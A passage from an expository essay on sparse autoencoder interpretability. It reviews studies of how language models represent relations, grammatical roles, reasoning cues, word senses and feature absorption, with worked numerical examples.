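An intervention is also necessary, since Menon and colleagues found features that correlated almost perfectly with a property but had no effect on the output. One could give the model pairs of sentences without entailment, ask whether the second must be true if the first is, and strengthen the feature. An entailment feature should change the answer from "no" to "yes", but so would any feature that promotes the word "yes". To distinguish them, one could also ask whether the first sentence could be true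 and the second false. An entailment feature should change that answer from "yes" to "no".

The same pairs would also give a dense direction to compare with the SAE's features. If that direction passed these tests and no single feature did, the model would represent entailment, but the SAE would have split that representation across several features or left it out. An omission would be unsurprising because writers seldom follow a sentence with one that it entails. A feature for entailment would therefore rarely be active in the SAE's training text and would do little to reduce the reconstruction error.

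## Analogy, opposites and grammatical roles

A feature for entailment would be active whenever one sentence follows from another. A relation between two words, such as the one between "hot" and "cold", could appear in an SAE in the same way, but there are other possibilities:

| Form | What a researcher would find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | a feature that is active when the text contains the relation | active at "cold" in "hot and cold" |
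| Offset | a constant difference between the directions for related words | "woman" − "man" = "queen" − "king" |
| Operator | a feature that makes the model apply the relation | makes the model continue "The opposite of hot is" with "cold" |

A model could have any of these without the others. An operator has to be active at "is", but a detector can respond only later, once the text contains a pair of opposites. An offset shows up only when someone compares several features and is not itself a feature, so reading the passages that activate each feature would never reveal it.

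Grammatical roles such as subject and object raise a further problem, because the model has to connect each noun with its role. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their lists of concepts would be identical.

### Parallelograms

The best-known offset comes from word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. In these embeddings, king − man + woman lands near queen, so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) describe an early search for such shapes in SAEs in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They subtracted the decoder directions of features for Gemma-2-2B from one another and clustered the differences with K-means, which groups nearby vectors into a chosen number of clusters. If a relation has a constant offset, the differences for all its word pairs should fall into one cluster. However, a dictionary of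 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and K-means returns clusters whether or not the data contain real groups, so a cluster counts as a finding only if its pairs share a recognisable relation.

An invented example with three entries per word shows what can go wrong:

| Word | Capital city | Location | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Vienna | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 3 | 11 |
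| Bern | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Vienna − Austria = (2, 0, −1)

Bern − Switzerland = (2, 0, −7)

The cosine similarity of the two differences is only 0.68, so K-means might put them in different clusters. Without the column for letters, both differences are (2, 0) and the words form a perfect parallelogram, with Vienna − Austria + Switzerland = (2, 3), which is Bern. If Bern were at (3, 3) instead, its difference from Switzerland would be (3, 0), which is parallel to (2, 0) but longer, and the shape would be a trapezoid. Li and colleagues also looked for trapezoids by scaling all differences to the same length before clustering.

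Li and colleagues searched among decoder directions and found mostly noise. To learn why, they examined the model's activations in an early layer, using word pairs with known relations. These were also far from forming parallelograms, partly because of word length. In layer 0, the differences between paired words' activations varied most along a direction that mainly reflected how much longer one word's last token was than the other's. Li and colleagues could not identify a meaning for some of the other distracting directions.

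They removed the distractions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which takes pairs labelled by relation and keeps the directions that separate different relations while holding pairs with the same relation close together. In the example, LDA would discard the number of letters, because it changes by 1 in one pair and by 7 in the other. After this step, the differences formed much tighter clusters, each for one relation.

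The clean clusters are therefore in the activations of a layer where the model has barely begun to process context. Li and colleagues do not report any among the SAE's decoder directions. LDA also used the labels to choose its projection directions, and it can separate even arbitrary groups if there are fewer pairs than entries in a vector (2,304 in this model). The clusters would need checking on word pairs that were not used to fit LDA, and Li and colleagues do not describe such a check.

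A model can have offsets even if its SAE features form no parallelograms. An SAE might rebuild the activation for "Vienna" from a feature for Austria and a feature for capital cities, and do the same for "Bern" with Switzerland. The activations would then form a parallelogram, but the dictionary would have no separate Vienna and Bern features to compare, and the offset would be the decoder direction of the capital-cities feature.

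Later work on activations also supports offsets. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found that replacing one subject with another, such as "doctor" with "lawyer", shifts the sentence's vector in nearly the same way whatever the rest of the sentence contains. In ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the shifts in analogous pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. But this test only replaced one word with another, and it doesn't confirm a constant offset for relations such as country and capital.

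The arrangement of SAE features is more informative about topics. Li and colleagues recorded which of about 16,000 features in Gemma's layer 12 were active in the same passages across 50,000 documents. Features that were often active together tended to have similar directions, far more than expected by chance. Features for mathematics and code formed a distinct region.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

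The best evidence for an operator comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark so that the next token would be the answer.

The features in this study come from a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder rather than an ordinary SAE. An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Its features are also sparse, but together they approximate the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of later layers as well as its own.

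Lindsey and colleagues traced how the features influenced one another and found three groups that matter for the answer:

| Part of the task | Where the features are active | What Lindsey and colleagues replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | last token, middle layers | antonym features with synonym features | a synonym of "small" |
| Operand | the word "small", early layers | features for small size with features for heat | the opposite of "hot" |
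| Language | last token, first few layers | features for one language with those for another | the answer in the other language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but both replacements worked in all three languages, and the model's output was in the language of the prompt.

The swaps rule out two simpler explanations. If the antonym features only promoted the word "large", the model would not have given the opposite of "hot" after the operand swap. If they were specific to English, replacing them with English-derived synonym features would not have produced a synonym in Chinese. Anthropic's summary for general readers says the shared features represent smallness and "oppositeness". The second name is a little broad, because according to Lindsey and colleagues the antonym features are active just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective, which makes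 them operators. They might be inactive on "hot and cold", where a detector of opposites should be active.

The features may respond to the word "opposite" rather than to the relation. All three prompts name the relation, so features that respond to "opposite", "contraire" and the Chinese equivalent would be active in each of them. A prompt that conveys the task only by example, such as "tall: short, hot: cold, small:", would show whether the same features are active when the relation isn't named.

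The operation was also hard to change. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their normal values, and the answer switched at about four times in each language. Such high values do not occur naturally, but the similar switching point suggests that the mechanism is much the same in the three languages. The encoder vectors of the synonym and antonym features all point in broadly similar directions, and even the least similar pair of decoder vectors is only slightly opposed, although the features' effects might suggest opposite directions.

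The method can show that the antonym features matter, but it misses the most important step, which is how the model gets from "small" and "opposite" to "large". The features affect the answer mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the method treats attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

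The languages share many features, but not all. Of the 27 features in the groups considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough in all three to remain in the simplified diagrams. The features that promote words for "large" also had stronger direct effects on the English words than on those in the other languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained several models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar transcoder features across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers. They found this pattern even when the training data contained no English.

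### Groups of features that are active together

An SAE may split an operator across many features and layers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for groups of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B instead of single ones. For each prompt, they took the five most active features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations along the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features active on more than 1 percent of ordinary tokens. Each remaining set of connected features is a module.

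The prompts combined a concept with a relation, as in "the capital city of China". Deng and colleagues selected the modules that seemed to represent "China" or "capital city", partly by hand. They then ablated one module and strengthened another, using prompts with a different format from those in which they had found the modules. Replacing the China module with the Nigeria module, for example, should change "Beijing" to "Abuja". The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer:

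| What they changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96 | 75 | 48 |
| Relation | 93 | 98 | 23 |
| Both | 90 | 64 | 19 |

Country facts covered capitals, currencies and languages. Translation was into Spanish, French or German. Across the five verb relations, steering succeeded in an average of 23 percent of cases. It succeeded in 81 percent of cases for the first letter and 31 percent for capitalisation, but never for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense.

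Deng and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A module for "capital city" can promote city names, and a module for Spanish can promote Spanish words. The module for the country or the word then determines which of these the model chooses. Antonyms have no comparable set of words to promote, because almost any verb is the antonym of some other verb. The model has to compute the answer from the particular input, and Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads do this. That fits the results from Claude, where the antonym features also worked through attention. On this account, the successful relation modules are closer to features for a category of answer than to true operators.

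The failure with antonyms does not contradict the successful swap in Claude, because the models and the kinds of dictionary were different, and Deng and colleagues used verbs such as "break", which have less obvious opposites than "small". The dictionary alone can make a large difference. When Deng and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with transcoders for Gemma, steering succeeded only about 27 percent of the time. Ablating their verb modules also reduced accuracy on country facts from 100 to 73 percent, so part of the modules' effect was general damage.

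Single features did nearly as well on country facts. Using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation, Deng and colleagues changed the concept in 83 percent of cases, the relation in 83 percent and both in 75 percent. The larger modules did 10 to 15 percentage points better, perhaps because the SAE had split each concept across several features or because changing more features has a bigger effect. Labels would have been a poor guide to the right features, since none of the modules for Spain contained a feature whose label mentioned Spain, and the labels for some translation modules referred to programming.

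### Subjects, objects and the words that fill them

If an activation were just the sum of the directions for "dog", "bit" and "man", it would be the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A model therefore needs a way to bind each word to its role. Zhang and McCoy propose that models do this with tensor products. They argue that using a separate direction for every combination, such as "dog as subject" and "dog as object", would require an impractically large number of directions for a whole language.

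A tensor product combines a vector for the word, called the filler, with a vector for the role. Each entry of one is multiplied by each entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. Let "dog" be (1, 0), "man" (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sums for the two sentences are:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
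| The man bit the dog | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each column stands for a role. The subject column is (1, 0), the vector for "dog", in the first sentence and (0, 1), the vector for "man", in the second. The same vector represents "dog" in both roles, so the model doesn't need to learn each combination of word and role separately.

Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from five verbs and 77 occupations that could each be subject or object. They used three language models and three sentence-embedding models. For the language models, they took the final layer's activation at the full stop, where the model has already processed the whole sentence.

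They then trained SAEs on these activations alone and compared the features with 159 reference concepts, each pairing a word with a position, such as "actor as subject" or "see as verb". A feature's quality is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sentence with the concept above one without it, with ties counting as half. The unsupervised SAEs used TopK, and Zhang and McCoy matched each feature to the concept it fit best on the training sentences before scoring it on new ones. The supervised SAEs had one feature per concept and an additional loss that rewarded the right match. A third kind involved no SAE training. Zhang and McCoy calculated its features from tensor products that they had fitted to the activations. The table gives the average quality in percent:

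| Model | Unsupervised | Supervised | Calculated from tensor products |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

A feature that ignores grammatical roles could score higher than the 94 to 98 percent that the unsupervised SAEs reach in the last three rows, so those scores are not strong evidence for features that bind words to roles. Suppose a feature is active whenever a sentence contains "actor", as subject or object. Among the sentences with a different subject, only 1 in 77 has "actor" as its object. The feature ties on those and ranks the rest correctly, so its quality for "actor as subject" is 1 − ½ × 1/77, or 99.4 percent. This feature would score 50 percent on a better test that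 used only sentences containing "actor", such as "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor".

The averages also don't show how many of the 159 concepts the unsupervised SAEs found, because several features can match the same concept. The descriptions were not very sparse either, since the SAEs for OLMo and GPT-OSS used 128 active features for sentences that differ in only three words.

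Linear probes give better evidence that the activations record roles. In Qwen3-8B, probes on the activation at the full stop identified the subject and the object correctly in 99.9 percent of sentences. If that activation recorded only which nouns were present, a probe would have to guess which one was the subject and would be right about half the time.

A general subject feature would have to be active for any noun in that role, so even a perfect feature for "actor as subject" would not be one. These sentences cannot test for a general subject feature because they all have a subject. The subject is also always the first noun. A passive sentence such as "the man was bitten by the dog" would show whether a feature tracks the grammatical subject, the first noun or the noun that performs the action. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for a subject feature in Pythia-70M and did not find one.

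Zhang and McCoy used passive sentences to test whether the models rely on the binding. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the next word should be "actor". They replaced activations in this prompt with those from a version about a linguist, then repeated the experiment with changes calculated from their tensor products. The two interventions had almost identical effects across layers and tokens, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models. In early layers, the change worked at the subject, where it does little more than swap one word for another. In late layers, it worked at the last token, where the model must already have selected the right noun.

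Relations between other entities may be less stable. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions such as "A is left of B, B is above C" in English, Chinese and Arabic, and asked how A and C were related. Linear probes for the relative positions worked best in the middle layers, where they explained at most 38 percent of the variation. An and colleagues conclude from probes, SAEs and interventions that models represent spatial information, but in fragments that differ between kinds of task.

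### Do SAEs miss how concepts combine?

Because SAEs are additive, some argue that they capture which concepts are present but not how they combine. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives the example of "surprise", which suggests joy next to "birthday" but anxiety next to "diagnosis". The paper proposes that models store information about combinations alongside the concepts, and that ordinary SAEs lose this information.

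Claflin tested this on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B with an SAE of 50,000 features. He added a second component that predicts the reconstruction error from the SAE's features. It has a linear part, which is a weighted sum of the feature activations, and a nonlinear part, which uses products such as fᵢfⱼ that are zero unless both features are active. Training the SAE and this component together reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3 percent compared with an SAE alone.

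Most of this improvement is not evidence about combinations. If dᵢ is a feature's decoder direction and wᵢ is what the linear part adds for the same feature, then

fᵢdᵢ + fᵢwᵢ = fᵢ(dᵢ + wᵢ)

The linear part therefore only gives each feature a different direction, which an ordinary SAE could have learned. Only the products can represent how two concepts interact, and they contributed little. In the separately trained version, the linear part made up 95.5 percent of the correction. For the jointly trained version, Claflin measured how much the reconstruction changed the model's predictions. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9 percent, the products alone by 8.6 percent and both together by 51.9 percent, so adding the products improved the reduction by one percentage point.

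Claflin also extracted 7,500 features from the nonlinear part and changed the value of one that was especially sensitive to the formality and emotion of a text. The effect on formal and informal words depended on how emotional the words were (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because the feature was chosen from thousands. He could not interpret the extracted features either, because they activated most strongly on tokens such as "that" and closing brackets.

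Sentences such as "the dog bit the man" are a stronger argument for the claim, because a list of separate concepts leaves out who bit whom. But an SAE can have features for combinations. Zhang and McCoy trained their supervised SAEs to have them, and the feature in Pythia-70M that stays active after a plural main subject combines number with a grammatical role. Some combinations may also need no feature of their own. When Deng and colleagues strengthened the modules for Nigeria and "language" together, the model answered "English", so later layers can combine two concepts that an SAE lists separately.

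An SAE loses the connection between its features. It treats "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two unrelated entries, although both involve the same word. In one test, Zhang and McCoy left out every sentence with certain nouns as the subject, including "professor", and others with certain nouns as the object. Tensor products fitted to the remaining sentences still explained 95 percent of the variation in the embeddings of the omitted ones, compared with 97 percent for ordinary new sentences. An SAE trained on the remaining sentences would have had no examples from which to learn a "professor as subject" feature.

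## Why many features follow words and not meanings

Even when a model represents both a word and the meaning it signals, its SAE may describe only the word. SAEs are trained to reconstruct the model's activations with few active features, which is easy for a word that recurs in the same form but may be harder for a meaning that writers express in many different ways. Ma and colleagues proved a version of this claim for a simplified case. They also tested features that seemed to represent reasoning and found that inserting a few typical words into unrelated text was often enough to activate them.

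### A theorem about cues

Suppose a model's activations on reasoning text have two parts. One is a fixed direction, v₁, for a cue such as the word "wait". The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. Ma and colleagues write the activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

where a is the strength of the cue and b is the overall size of the variation. The vector g is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 directions, all perpendicular to the cue and to one another. Its average squared length is 1.

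They then assume a perfect dictionary, with one feature for the cue and one for each direction of variation. Without a sparsity penalty, these features could reconstruct every activation exactly, so any loss must come from the penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, each feature can be considered separately. If x is the activation's size along a feature's direction, the best value z for that feature minimises

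(x − z)² + λ|z|

For positive x, setting the derivative 2(z − x) + λ to zero gives z = x − λ/2. If x is between −λ/2 and λ/2, the best z is zero. The penalty therefore moves every value outside this range toward zero by λ/2.

The cue is one large value, so the SAE keeps a − λ/2 of it. The variation consists of many small values, each typically about b/√(k − 1). The more directions it covers, the more of these values fall below the threshold. The theorem limits the average squared length of the variation that the SAE keeps:

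variation kept ≤ b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Here u is the threshold divided by the typical size of the variation along one direction. Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so that the cue and the variation are equally large and the threshold is 0.1. The table gives the share of the squared length that survives:

| Directions of variation | Typical size along each | Theorem's limit for the variation | Exact value for the variation | Exact value for the cue |
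|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 48% | 15% | 81% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 81% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 81% |

A second theorem covers TopK SAEs, which recover at most this share of the variation:

K / (k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

In a vector with 4,096 entries, the variation can cover up to 4,095 directions. The limit is then about 10 percent for K = 20 and 63 percent for K = 128, while the actual shares would be about 5 and 20 percent. The effect is therefore weaker in SAEs that allow more active features.

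### What the theorem assumes

Ma and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their experiments, not to describe how SAEs train. A real SAE has to learn its dictionary, and it may not find the right directions. It also can't use negative activations, so it would need two features for each direction of variation.

The most important assumption is that reasoning has no fixed direction of its own, so the cue is the only thing in the formula that all pieces of reasoning share. If they also shared, for example, a direction for drawing a conclusion, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue. A dense direction would do no better than an SAE in this setting. The variation averages to zero, so subtracting the average activation on other text from the average on reasoning would leave only the cue. The theorem describes what happens if a model represents a meaning differently each time, but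 it doesn't prove that models do this.

Grammatical number is unlikely to fit the assumption, because it has only two values in English and the model needs the same information about every plural subject to choose the verb. Negation may not fit either, since a dense direction computed from English sentences also works in other languages. The theorem gives no reason to expect an SAE to lose either. An SAE is more likely to lose causality, because an icy road that causes a fall and a tax cut that causes a deficit may have little in common apart from the connective. Computing dense directions from causes stated without a connective, and checking whether they agree across topics, would help settle this.

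### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues looked for candidate features by comparing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text, as earlier studies of reasoning features had done. The reasoning came from a collection of difficult mathematics problems and a collection of general questions. They cut all texts into pieces of at most 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece.

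They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then d is 0.8. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking method, they took the top 100 features, or slightly fewer where not enough qualified. In the 14 main combinations, the selected features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so these features did distinguish reasoning from other text.

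For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active. They inserted three of the tokens, two of the two-token phrases or one three-token phrase into ordinary web text. They tried eight ways of doing this and kept the one with the largest effect. A d of at least 0.8 between the texts with and without the insertion counted as a large effect, at least 0.5 as medium and at least 0.2 as small. The table shows the percentage of candidates in each class for four of the configurations with mathematics problems:

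| Model and layer | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

In the main configurations, 45 to 90 percent of the candidates showed at least a small effect. With the other eight configurations included, the range is 43 to 96 percent. These percentages count weak and strong effects together. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, more than half of the candidates responded, but almost none responded strongly. The SAEs for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 come from different releases, so the difference in results between the two may come from the SAEs as much as from the models.

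A feature that responds weakly to "therefore" might respond much more strongly to an actual deduction, so a small effect does not show that the feature detects only words. Ma and colleagues compared the strengths for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. The average activation was 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 on ordinary text with inserted tokens and 558.3 on reasoning text, so the insertion produced 94 percent of the increase seen on reasoning text. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, which gives only 36 percent. A few very active features dominate the averages, so the median is a better guide to the typical candidate. In this configuration, the inserted tokens seem to explain only part of that candidate's response to reasoning.

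### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Some candidates did not respond to inserted tokens but might still detect a style of writing. Ma and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the passages that most activated such a feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and it counted if the activation exceeded half of the feature's highest value on the original passages. The other was a paraphrase that preserved the reasoning but should not activate the feature, and it counted if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that highest value.

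Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. It then judged the feature on all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 features it examined in the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, and none of those it examined in the other configurations.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on passages that divide a problem into parts, such as one that multiplies 63 by 400 in two steps, first by 4 and then by 100. It was also active on a passage about packing china, whose narrator wraps the plates "separately" and cushions the cups "individually". It was inactive on a paraphrase that calculated the time from half past ten to noon. Several other features followed first-person planning phrases such as "First, I need to", whatever the plan was about.

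Ma and colleagues also strengthened three of the top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B during generation. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9 percent to between 13.6 and 33.3 percent, and none of the three improved accuracy on competition mathematics. They treat this experiment only as a supplementary check, because earlier work had raised scores on such tests by simply changing the words a model produces, without engaging its reasoning.

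### Whether the criteria are too strict

A feature can pass the counterexample test only if it has almost no exceptions. A feature that handles 95 percent of paraphrases correctly would still fail on two or three out of fifty random ones, and Gemini was choosing its paraphrases to make the feature fail. Ma and colleagues did not run the procedure on a feature already known to be abstract, so it is unclear how often the test would reject one. In the test's favour, the counterexamples had to be clear failures, and Gemini usually found them within two rounds.

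Some of the counterexamples depend on a narrow definition of reasoning. The passage about china states a goal, chooses a method and puts the steps in order, which many people would call practical reasoning. A feature for planning would be counted as a mistake if it activated on this passage. Some paraphrases also changed more than the wording. One original passage works through a subtraction problem about stickers in the first person ("the operation I need to perform is subtraction"), while the paraphrase simply states which numbers to subtract. A feature for deliberation could reasonably activate on the original and not the paraphrase.

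The choice of candidates also limits the conclusion. In the Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. Most candidates therefore fit one collection's subject or style, and their failure is weak evidence about whether the dictionary contains a better feature that ranked lower. Ma and colleagues also do not rule out that some features respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or that many features together represent reasoning.

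The results on reasoning features do not carry over directly to grammar, because number and negation have much clearer definitions than reasoning, and researchers can compare sentences that differ in one word instead of two collections that differ in subject, style and length. Some agreement features in Pythia-70M have also passed a similar test, since an attractor is in effect an inserted plural noun that should not change the verb.

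Testing negation features by token insertion requires some care, because inserting "not" into "She is at the store" creates a real negation, whereas inserting "wait" into a news story does not create reasoning. Even a perfect negation feature should therefore respond to the inserted "not". A fair test would insert the word where it does not negate anything, as in "not only" or a quotation of the word. The negation features that pass tests in eight languages have not been tested this way. Gemma's feature might well fail, since it is active mainly on the negation markers.

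### One word with several senses

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space", which can mean outer space or the gap between someone's teeth. The shared word has the same sense in half of the 1,112 pairs and different senses in the other half. Most other tests of meaning change the words and keep the meaning.

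For each pair, they checked whether the same SAE feature was the most active one at the shared word. A feature that follows meaning should come out on top in both sentences only if the sense is the same. A feature that follows the word should come out on top in both cases. The table shows how often the top feature was the same in publicly available SAEs for three models:

| Model | Pairs with the same sense | Pairs with different senses |
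|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

In GPT-2 small, a word's sense clearly makes a difference, but the same feature still comes first in most pairs with different senses. In the other two models, the difference is only four percentage points, which could be due to chance with 556 pairs of each kind.

Some features do separate senses. When "space" meant outer space, the top feature in GPT-2 small promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". When it meant a gap, the top feature promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The SAEs separated senses better from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onwards, which is unsurprising because the model can only bring in context through attention.

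Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs and found that the standard ReLU type did better than TopK and JumpReLU. In the fourth layer, ReLU had an F1 score of 0.76, with same-sense pairs as the positive class, and the others scored between 0.62 and 0.67. An SAE whose top feature depended only on the word would score 0.67, so the others did no better than that. However, the ReLU SAE used 531 active features to describe a vector of 768 entries, so its better score may mainly show that an SAE can separate senses when it hardly has to be sparse.

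The test considers only the most active feature, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An SAE that represents "space" with a strong feature for the word and a weaker one for astronomy would fail the test, even though its features distinguish the two senses. Minegishi and colleagues also compared the full sets of feature activations and found larger differences between senses than in the model's raw activations. But they compared only pairs with different senses, and pairs with the same sense might differ just as much.

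The same design would also work for grammatical words. "Since" introduces a cause in "Since it was icy, he fell" and a time in "Since Monday, he has felt ill". A feature for causality should be active only in the first sentence, while one that detects causal connectives would probably be active in both.

### Abstract labels for single words

A feature for one word can easily receive an abstract label, because the passages that contain the word tend to share a theme. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) gives two examples from Gemma-3-27B. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but it consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever". Another has the label "energetic social activities and atmospheres", but it activates most strongly on "lively", in passages about debates, music and places.

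As with the feature that was active on "Hates" in film titles, the top passages fit the labels but are not enough to test them. If the label about eternal states is right, the feature should respond to "The treaty has no end date" but not to "The noodles took forever". If the feature detects the word "forever", it should do the reverse. It could also fall in between, activating most on "forever" and less on "eternal" and "permanent", which the highest activations alone would not show.

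Meng and colleagues found these cases with a Gemma model that they trained to describe a feature without seeing any example passages. Instead, they add the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations. For the two features above, the model produced "forever" and "lively atmosphere". The first description is closer to the evidence than Neuronpedia's label, but the second is still broader than the word "lively".

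This method cannot yet replace tests on new sentences. Its training examples are Neuronpedia labels, selected by a language model for quality, so it may learn to repeat their mistakes. The best version agreed with Neuronpedia on 52 to 81 percent of new features, depending on the test set, but this does not show that its descriptions are correct, because the Neuronpedia labels are questionable. Meng and colleagues also selected their examples, so the examples do not show how often labels are too abstract.

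### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also damage a general feature that does exist. A specific feature takes over some of the cases that the general feature should cover, and the general feature stays off for them. Chanin and colleagues call this problem feature absorption, and Ma and colleagues distinguish it from their theorem.

In an invented example, an SAE has a feature for plural nouns, with direction (1, 0), and a feature for words about children, with direction (0, 1). The activation for "children" is (1, 1). The SAE can reconstruct it with both features at 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. It can also learn a single feature for the word "children", with direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty falls to 1.41λ. A TopK SAE benefits too, because it needs one active feature instead of two.

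The plural feature would then be active on "dogs" and "tables" but not on "children". The model would still represent "children" as plural in the usual way, but the SAE would have moved that information into the feature for the word "children". One sign of this would be the overlap between the two features' decoder directions, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in this example. On minimal pairs the plural feature would look unreliable, and someone might wrongly conclude that it detects a list of words.

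Absorption is a particular problem for relations with a common marker. "Because" is frequent enough to have its own feature, and that feature could absorb the causality direction. A general causality feature, if there was one, would then be inactive in the sentences researchers usually use to look for it. They would find the "because" feature instead and might wrongly conclude that the SAE has no general one. Searching sentences without connectives would avoid this.

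Absorption also makes ablation results harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues found that ablating a feature for a single word usually lowers the model's logit for that word, so the model depends on many of these features. But ablating a feature for "children" that has absorbed the plural would also affect the verb. If ablating it made "is" more likely than "are", the feature would carry information about number, but it might not represent number in general.

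### Tying features to neighbouring tokens

If many features follow words because of the training objective, a different objective might produce more features that follow meanings. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) observe that the topic of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while parts of speech and word forms change often. They therefore reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for high-level features and train these to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens. The other 80 percent have no such constraint and represent whatever the high-level features miss.

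The reward compares each token with its own neighbour and with tokens from other texts in the same training batch. For one token, the main part of the added loss is

−ln(exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …))

where s is the cosine similarity between the high-level features at the token and at the one before it, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities to tokens from other texts. With one other text and s₁ = 0.1, the loss is 0.37 if s is 0.9 and 0.60 if s is 0.3. The comparison with other texts prevents the SAE from giving every token the same high-level features.

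Bhalla and colleagues tested temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B by training linear probes on their features. These probes were clearly better than probes on two standard types of SAE at identifying the subject of an exam question and the question a token came from. They identified parts of speech about as well. The temporal SAEs also reconstructed the activations almost as well as the standard types. In Gemma, the temporal SAE explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with 75 and 76 percent for the others.

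Stronger ties between tokens did have a cost. The table shows how three changes to the training affected the accuracy of probes with five features in Pythia-160M:

| Change | Subject of the question | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the features are high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Comparison with a random earlier token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| No comparison with other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

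The first two changes helped the SAE recognise the passage but made parts of speech harder to detect.

The method also defines meaning too narrowly for most of the notions discussed here. A feature for the scope of "not" has to switch off at "she" in "He is not here, but she is", and the added loss penalises such changes in high-level features. Negation, contrast and cause would therefore probably end up among the other features, with word forms and punctuation. The overall sentiment of a review is a better candidate for a high-level feature because it often stays the same for many sentences, but a feature that changes slowly may miss a late reversal. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts and noticed that some features stayed active after the subject changed.

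### One description for a whole passage

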